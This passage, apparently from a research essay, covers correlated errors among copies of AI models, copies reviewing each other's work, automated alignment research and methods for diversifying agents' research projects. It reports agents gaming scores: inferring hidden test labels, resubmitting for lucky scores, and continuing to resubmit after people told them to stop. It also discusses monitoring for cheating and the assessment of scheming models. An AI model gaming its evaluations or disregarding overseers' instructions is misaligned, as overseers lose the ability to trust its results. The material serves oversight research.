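where the last term is the reviewer's miss rate on this author's errors. A review by a copy isn't worthless, since it is often easier to spot a mistake than to avoid making it. But it adds nothing if the reviewer overlooks exactly what the author overlooked.

Adding more copies may not help much either. Suppose five-ninths of the author's errors are blind spots that every copy overlooks, and each copy independently misses 10% of the rest. One copy then misses 60% of the errors, as before. A second copy lowers the share of results with undetected errors from 6% to 5.6%, and a hundred more would barely lower it further. A person who misses 30% of errors, independently of the copies, would lower it to 3% working alone and to 1.8% working with one copy.

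### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 60% figure that Gradient Institute cites. When two of the 71 models in the study both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, across a set of 14,042 questions. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% for random picks.

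Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would fall for them too. Part of the effect among accurate models could also come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

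Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. If two models are each 90% accurate on questions with ten options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.81. If they agree 90% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.47. A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means that they agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

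Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this reflects quality, since the better models also resembled the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

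Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence bears on another, for example whether the first implies the second, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. By the same measure, the human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. When the nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

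People disagree about many of these items, so a model can be marked wrong just for choosing the less popular reading. The shared errors don't seem limited to language models used as judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares them with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and reports that both kinds make errors on the same items, including when each company's stronger model does the judging.

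### Models that review their own family's work

These studies mostly compare different models, but a laboratory that uses copies needs to know what happens when a model checks its own answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off* with 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much a checker would help if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. This benefit is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share the solver gets right without a checker.

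Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the checker also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points.

Checking helped least when models checked their own work, somewhat more when they checked work from their own family, and most when they checked work from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Training in reasoning made models better at solving problems and at checking other families' work, but reduced the benefit of checking their own. One reason may be that these models already check themselves as they go. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, which may have left fewer errors for a further check by the same model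 to catch.

Checking also helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where a checker needs nearly the same knowledge as the solver. If a model has learned something false about how neural networks behave, its copies have learned it too.

Starting the review in a new session helps. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that ten leading models were too lenient toward actions they had just taken, and much less so toward the actions of other models or people. A new session should remove the leniency that comes from the conversation, but the blind spots in the weights remain.

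*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) comes closest to testing the example of the author and the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude together found 43% of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 57%. Both models missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent, so they still had blind spots in common.

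But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, with no statistically significant difference. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude did best on the programs, but every outside model did better than it on the tutorials.

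Song's data have serious weaknesses, most of which he discloses. He couldn't check the records of the Claude reviews against the original output. Software matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the matching could have made Claude look worse than it was. The result still agrees with Lu and colleagues' much larger study, in which outside checkers also helped more.

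### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested copies of Claude on alignment problems where a score decides which methods work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered,

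$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the trained model, $a_{\text{weak}}$ that of the weak teacher, and $a_{\text{strong}}$ what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000. The researchers then tried the agents' best method on two kinds of data the agents hadn't used to develop it. According to Import AI (2026), it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. A second agent method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

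The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, some noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). An agent could try a new training method in about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. Each team tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers held back a further benchmark that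 the team never saw.

Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untreated model on the held-back benchmark. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Improving only one benchmark wasn't enough to produce a method that generalized.

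For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human proposal that passed the check on general ability scored above zero. The comparison was uneven because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. It is therefore better evidence of the value of many attempts than of who has better ideas.

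### Variety among the parallel researchers

Without guidance, Wen and colleagues' nine agents soon converged on a few kinds of method, such as training a model on its own outputs. When each agent started with a different broad direction, the group's methods stayed more varied, and its score rose faster and ended higher.

Chen and colleagues' agents were even more likely to choose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference training. But the similarity did no obvious harm here. Variety didn't rise along with the scores, and starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help.

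The studies may differ because of what was already known. For most of the ten faults, the literature offered a method that works fairly well, and every agent read the same survey of it. If the first idea is good, there is less to gain from a second. Chen and colleagues' evidence on this point is also limited, because a score that rises throughout a narrow search can still end up lower than it would have in a broader one. When they made an agent reject ideas that weren't novel enough, its method for power seeking did much better than the usual one in a separate audit, but its method for sycophancy did worse.

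### Claude as author and reviewer

In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude models filled nearly every role. Copies of Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, and another copy checked each program for forbidden shortcuts before it could run. After the runs, Opus 4.8 also decided which suspected cases of cheating were real. Chen, Wen and Kirchner add in their Anthropic blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the separate audits, which were simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior.

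Claude confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The true rate could be higher, since the count includes only the cheating Claude detected. If it missed 60% of the cheating, the true rate would be about 6%.

The main results depend little on that figure. If every copy of Claude believes in a method that doesn't work, the trained model still does badly on the tests. Many of the scores came from fixed rules, and the operating system kept the held-back data out of the agents' reach. Shared blind spots are therefore less dangerous in research with a measurable outcome. They can stop a group from finding a better method, but they can much less easily make a bad method look good.

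However, a measurement protects only against problems it can detect. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but their check had too few questions to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods passed this check in all ten cases, even though they lowered the models' ability to follow instructions every time, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of the cases.

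The audit was also a weaker check in their most realistic experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet's goal was to raise the audit score, so the audit no longer provided a separate test. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released.

### When nobody can score the result

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the most important alignment work can't rely on scores. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. One such task is deciding what a good result on an honesty test implies about a much more capable model. Another is combining many studies into a single estimate of how likely that model is to be secretly working against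 its developers.

Even if the AI researchers aren't sabotaging anything, errors can still get through. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors left over will tend to be those that people don't notice. Reviewers may also not think to look for some kinds of error. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Researchers in most fields eventually discover such errors when later work fails, but with a very capable model, they may discover them only after releasing it.

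Copies make the second task harder, because their studies share more than the studies of separate people would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but all rest on the same doubtful assumption. To put numbers on this, suppose the chance that the model is scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 in $2^{10}$, a chance of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would have come out well anyway. The chance of scheming is then

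$$\frac{0.9/1024 + 0.1}{1 + 0.9/1024 + 0.1} \approx 9\%.$$

Even if every paper reported its experiment correctly, the combined estimate would still be about 90 times too low, and ten thousand more papers with the same assumption wouldn't correct it.

Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues mention the nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light needed a medium to travel through. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect shared assumptions to be a bigger problem among copies, but they don't measure how much bigger.

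Arcadia Impact, which runs automated alignment projects, offers some evidence in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. It asked a group of Claude agents to collect evidence for a claim about Claude's influence on AI safety researchers and to write a blog post, which AI judges scored. The agents noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because they had mostly resubmitted it and waited for a lucky score. People told them to try something else, but they went back to resubmitting.

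A second group, running on a different Claude model, behaved the same way. Both groups thought of the same odd piece of evidence, the share of changes to a testing program that Claude had written. Their agreement may reflect a shared habit more than the strength of the evidence. The instructions had fixed the post's conclusion in advance, which may have made the agents take the task less seriously.

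Similar habits can also be useful. In another Arcadia project, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests for themselves and produced a sound result. When Arcadia ran the project again, the new agents did much the same.

### Checks that don't share the weights

Instead of relying on copies to read each other's reports, a laboratory can read the code, as the journal editor in the society of 936 agents did, run it, and repeat the experiment from scratch. Running the code or repeating the experiment can show that a method fails even if the reviewers expected it to work.

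Held-out tests also add a good deal of protection, but only if the data are new. Wen and colleagues set aside harder questions from the same subjects, and some of the agents' shortcuts worked on those as well. The team now recommends testing on entirely separate datasets, which would catch a trick that depends on one dataset but not an assumption built into every dataset the laboratory thinks of using.

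Outside reviewers can help with questions that no experiment settles. Gradient Institute recommends combining human review, fixed rules and AI judges with different training histories. Results from Song and from Lu and colleagues suggest that a capable model from another family will catch some errors that copies miss, but Kohli's results suggest that a panel of such models is equivalent to only two or three independent judges. Human reviewers can also overlook problems. At Arcadia, a researcher who knew one project well thought it had gone smoothly and didn't notice that an agent had spent part of its time exploiting noise in the score.

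How much these checks reduce the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe depends on what share of a copy's errors each kind of reviewer misses on questions that are hard to judge. They suggest measuring this with questions that experts can answer but the reviewers can't, or with finished research projects too recent to be in a model's training data. In both cases somebody already knows the answer, so an experimenter could count the errors that copies, other models and people each miss. Song did such a count, but only for planted errors in ordinary programs and documents.

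## Whether variety can be restored

Nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one. They used more varied methods and scored higher when each started with a different broad direction. Only their instructions had changed, not their weights. This supports a third view, that copies choose similar methods mainly because laboratories give them all the same instructions. If so, a laboratory can vary the copies' methods by giving them different assignments, while keeping their common knowledge and goals.

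### Why a community should split up

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess at the structure and build models of it. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives a single chemist the better chance. All the chemists are rational, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

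Kitcher asked how a "philosopher-monarch" with control over the chemists would divide them. Suppose $n$ of the $N$ chemists use crystallography and the rest build models, and that at most one method can work. In one version of his model, the chance that somebody succeeds is

$$p_1\big(1-e^{-kn}\big) + p_2\big(1-e^{-k(N-n)}\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the methods' chances of success with unlimited effort and $k$ measures how quickly extra workers help. The best division is

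$$n = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}.$$

With 100 chemists, $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.3$ and $k = 0.05$, the monarch should put 55 on crystallography and 45 on model building. The community then has a 74% chance of success, compared with 50% if everybody uses the better method.

Nobody assigns scientists to methods in real communities, but ambition can partly spread them out. Suppose each chemist wants only to win a prize for the discovery, and everybody using the successful method is equally likely to get it. Chemists then have less reason to choose a crowded method. In this example, they stop switching when 66 are on crystallography and 34 are building models, which gives a 73% chance of success. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the priority rule, which rewards only the first discoverer, has a similar effect. It works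 especially well where a second success adds little to the first. Romero (2017) objects that this defence assumes too much about whether findings can be replicated, and that the rule discourages people from checking findings.

Prizes can also fail to spread researchers across different methods. If a method yields no progress until several people are working on it, nobody gains by switching alone. Kitcher's solution was the laboratory director, who can move a whole group of students at once.

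A laboratory that runs copies can decide which approach each one works on. Kitcher called scientists "altruistically rational" if they would work on a theory they think inferior because the community needs somebody to do so. He conceded that this was a bloodless ideal for people, but a copy that follows its instructions comes close to it. It can believe that crystallography is the better method and still spend a week building molecular models. The laboratory can also have some copies repeat earlier experiments, since copies don't need the credit that people get for being first.

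Common goals seem to help. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with a team of agents that each served one user. The teams did worse in all four settings tested. Having a team leader and clearly stated priorities improved the teams' results when the agents shared a budget. Rivalry may explain only part of the difference, because separate agents also have to communicate.

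### Ten copies and ten projects

Copies with the same goal still need some way to choose different projects. Suppose a laboratory has ten copies and ten equally promising projects. If all the copies have the same favorite and pick it, the group covers one project. If each copy picks at random, without knowing what the others have picked, the expected number of projects covered is

$$10\,\big(1 - 0.9^{10}\big) \approx 6.5.$$

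If the laboratory numbers both the copies and the projects, and tells each copy to take the project with its own number, the group covers all ten projects without exchanging any messages. Ten people could follow the same rule, but someone assigned a dull project might spend much of their time on another person's.

Random choice leaves fewer projects uncovered when there are more copies than projects. Thirty copies choosing at random from ten projects cover about 9.6 of them on average. But somebody still has to write the list of projects, and the copies often fail to choose randomly.

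Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested groups of four copies that couldn't communicate. Each copy decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group's loss was $(f - \tfrac{1}{3})^2$, where $f$ was the fraction that took part. If every copy independently took part with probability one third, the average loss would be 0.056.

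The prompts usually included an identifier, such as a string of 32 random digits and letters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if they treated it as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This worked when each copy had its own random identifier, with losses of 0.041 to 0.051. When all four copies had the same identifier, they made the same choice in about nine groups out of ten, and the loss rose to about 0.2. Identifiers that begin with the time of their creation failed differently, because they were all distinct but started with the same low digits, so more than 90% of the copies took part.

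Telling the copies to choose randomly and independently wasn't enough. When the copies shared an identifier, 61% of the Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups were still unanimous. When the copies were numbered from 1 to 4 without an explanation of the numbers, Sol's second copy took part 2% of the time and its third copy every time. Giving each copy its own random number between 0 and 1 did work. In all 768 answers from three models, a copy took part exactly when its number was below one third. A laboratory should therefore generate the random numbers in ordinary code and give them to the copies. The agents in Anthropic's game experiment that all gave their branches the same name could have used such numbers too.

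Very large groups can share a project that comes with a long list of separate tasks. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But the theorem already had a proof, so the agents had much less need to decide which approach to try.

### Drawing a project by lot

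Agents that choose their own research don't start with such a list. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports a study by Averroes Labs in which 120 AI agents each chose a project in AI safety. The effective number of projects was only about 60, but it rose to about 890 when the agents picked projects by weighted random draw.

Each agent carried out the draw by itself:

1. Divide the field into five to ten distinct options, and write down two or three concrete projects under each.
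2. Give each option a weight for how much promising work it contains, going by the example projects and not by how important the area sounds. Don't lower the weight because the option seems crowded.
3. Run a program that picks one option at random according to the weights.
4. Divide that option into narrower ones and repeat the process, until the draw produces a single question that a first experiment could test.

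The method spreads agents widely because it repeats the draw. Suppose two agents write identical lists and have a one-in-five chance of drawing the same option in each round. After four rounds, they will be on the same project only once in 625 attempts.

Listing options and then picking a favorite did not, by itself, make agents' choices clearly more varied than those of agents that had no help. The agents could evidently think of alternatives, but they tended to rank the same ones first.

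A fifteenfold rise in the effective number of projects would only about double the number of different projects that 120 agents work on. If the agents chose evenly among 60 projects, they would work on about 52 of them, and about 119 of the 7,140 pairs of agents would choose the same project. If they chose evenly among 890, they would work on about 112, and about 8 pairs would choose the same one. With 10,000 agents, the number of projects under way would rise from 60 to 890, so the draw becomes more valuable as the swarm grows.

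The draw will sometimes assign an agent to a project it considers worse than its favorite. Averroes Labs couldn't measure how much is lost this way, though it judges the draw worthwhile in a field with many agents. Suppose the favorite has a 10% chance of a useful result and the drawn project, which nobody else has taken, has a 6% chance. If a second agent on the same project adds nothing, the draw is the better choice whenever there is more than a 40% chance that somebody else is already working on the favorite. With 120 agents spread at random over 60 projects, that chance is 86%. But if the project needs several workers, or if the agent is alone in the field, the draw makes things worse.

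The study's headline figures are also limited evidence about copies of one model, because Fantl doesn't break the crowding down by model. Copies may crowd more or less than these agents did. He adds that people spread out far more than agents do, so the draw would be most useful to a laboratory that has replaced its staff with agents.

Such a laboratory can put the procedure in every copy's instructions. Reaching other people's agents is harder, so Averroes Labs published the method as an open letter and tested about 50 versions on about 5,300 agents searching for a research direction. A better title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that ran the procedure from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Agents skipped versions that gave orders. OpenAI agents reviewing the literature never opened the letter in 221 attempts, so even agents willing to spread out may never learn that they should.

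### What other remedies cost

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to increase variety. If copies choose experiments A, B and C with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10%, doubling the temperature changes these to about 52, 28 and 20%, and the effective number of projects rises from 1.9 to 2.6. However, temperature normally affects every token, including those in code and calculations, where an unlikely token is often a mistake. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) notes that earlier studies often found that higher temperatures increased variety but reduced quality.

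Ibrahim and colleagues tested methods that change only the prompt. They asked three models for short stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, and collected 150 answers at a time. In one method, they told the model to make its answer stand out from others it might give to the same request. In another, they had the model name five broad directions, then asked for 30 answers in each. They call these methods anchorless because the model never sees earlier answers. For comparison, they tested anchored methods, in which the model wrote a first set of answers, then was shown some of them and told to write something different.

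Variety here is the average distance between answers, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity. The instruction to stand out raised it by 0.04 to 0.06 and used about 10% more tokens. Combining that instruction with the five directions raised it by 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the model. With GPT-5.4, the combination used 1.6 times as many tokens as ordinary prompting. The best anchored method gave about the same variety but used 3.7 times as many.

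About seven answers from the combined method were as varied as 150 ordinary ones by another measure, based on how evenly answers covered different regions of meaning. Automatic measures of quality also improved. So for these tasks at least, the method increased variety with little drawback except using more tokens. But embedding-based measures can count different wording as different ideas, and no human judges rated the answers. The result also may not carry over to research, because research ideas have to hold up in experiments and slogans don't.

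Sending all copies the same list of ideas to avoid may add little variety. In one of the anchored methods, every request included the same three earlier answers, and the new answers moved away from them but didn't cover many more regions. Copies that all avoid the same ideas may converge on the next most obvious one.

Personas and roles are equally easy to assign, and copies given different personas matched less often in the city-naming game. But roles may not produce the ideas they are meant to encourage, because a copy told to be a maverick may simply write what the model predicts a maverick would write. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes Research City, a community of some ten thousand agents that includes mavericks, followers and skeptics. Its laboratories submitted about 150 proposals to a panel of AI judges. The proposals scored far lower for boldness than for method and value,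 so either bold proposals were scarce or the judge of boldness was too harsh.

A central planner can enforce variety more directly. In *Praxist* (2026), a planner divides research into cells and limits how many agents can work on the same kind of mechanism, the same part of the system or the same purpose. The limits are strict at the start and become targets later, so more agents can work on a good result once the group has found one. This adds a layer of management, and the cells can only be as good as the planner's understanding of what the field contains.

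Choosing ideas for the whole group at once may increase variety with very little loss of quality. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) tested ways to pick a research direction for each of many people from a list of candidates suited to that person. Picking each person's best match produced many similar projects. Adding a small penalty for overlap made the projects considerably more varied and kept 99.9% of the average match quality. Maximizing variety alone reduced match quality noticeably. The penalty had so little effect on match quality partly because different people had different candidates, whereas copies with the same background would start from nearly the same list.

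An assignment meant to add variety can also clash with the rest of a copy's work. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates scientists who take an AI's advice on part of a problem. Drawing the advice at random from the best current solutions helped only when the scientists could solve that part more or less separately from the rest. A random draw is therefore better for choosing a project than for choosing a component for a project already under way.

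Isolated subgroups give chance differences time to develop, as in the simulations where loosely linked groups learned the most. In Research City, several laboratories that never exchanged a message tested the same claim and didn't all reach the same answer. If they had been in contact, they might have settled on one answer without noticing that the evidence was mixed. However, isolated groups repeat each other's work and learn of discoveries late. Starting new copies with fresh contexts, as Cai and colleagues did to free stuck runs, offers some of the benefit without the isolation, because each new copy still inherits the files.

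Separate fine-tuning goes further because it changes the priors themselves. A laboratory could train some copies on neglected literature, such as old papers on symbolic logic, and others on biology. Each resulting model would then need its own safety tests. The models would also read each other's caches less reliably, and they would become harder to merge the longer they trained apart. A little training may change little, as when a single example of an odd metaphor for time had no effect on a model's answers.

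Mixing model families avoids the training but has the same drawbacks for sharing, and the models may be less different than they look. Ezaki and colleagues gave the same identifiers to GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini models, with target rates between one fifth and one third. The models made the same choice 91 to 95% of the time, compared with 53% for independent choices. They didn't test mixed groups, but replacing half of the Sol copies with Gemini copies would probably have left the groups about as unanimous. Giving each copy a random number solved the problem of unanimity with almost no extra effort.

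### Ideas that aren't on the list

Most of these remedies spread copies over ideas the model can already produce. The weighted draw picks from options the agent has listed, and the anchorless method divides its answers among directions the model has named.

There is no sharp boundary between the ideas a model can think of and those it can't, because what it thinks of depends on the question. Suppose a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing a particular idea when asked for any good research idea, but a 1 in 50 chance when asked about the right area of the field. If 600 copies get the general question, the chance that at least one proposes the idea is about 0.06%. If the laboratory divides the field into 600 areas and assigns one to each copy, the chance is 2%. Assigning areas can therefore make a practically unreachable idea merely unlikely, as long as the laboratory's list includes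 the right area and the copy doesn't dismiss the idea after writing it down.

Neither the Averroes study nor Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments show how often this happens, because they measured how far apart the choices were, not whether any were new to the model. Evidence from larger projects is discouraging. The 936 agents that Maier describes got their topics from many people and ran on a mix of models, yet they produced few new ideas. Most of the null hypotheses that the 26 models left out would also still be missing after a random draw, because a program can pick "no effect" only if an agent has listed it as an option.

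People can add their own ideas to those the copies propose, but this doesn't guarantee better results. Human ideas didn't help the agents in Anthropic's study of ten alignment faults, though most of those faults already had fairly good remedies. A harder test would use problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training ended. An experimenter could give 1,000 copies the same brief, assign each of another 1,000 a different part of the field, and count how many of the known solutions each group proposes. If both groups missed the same solutions, the laboratory would have to look for those ideas outside the model.
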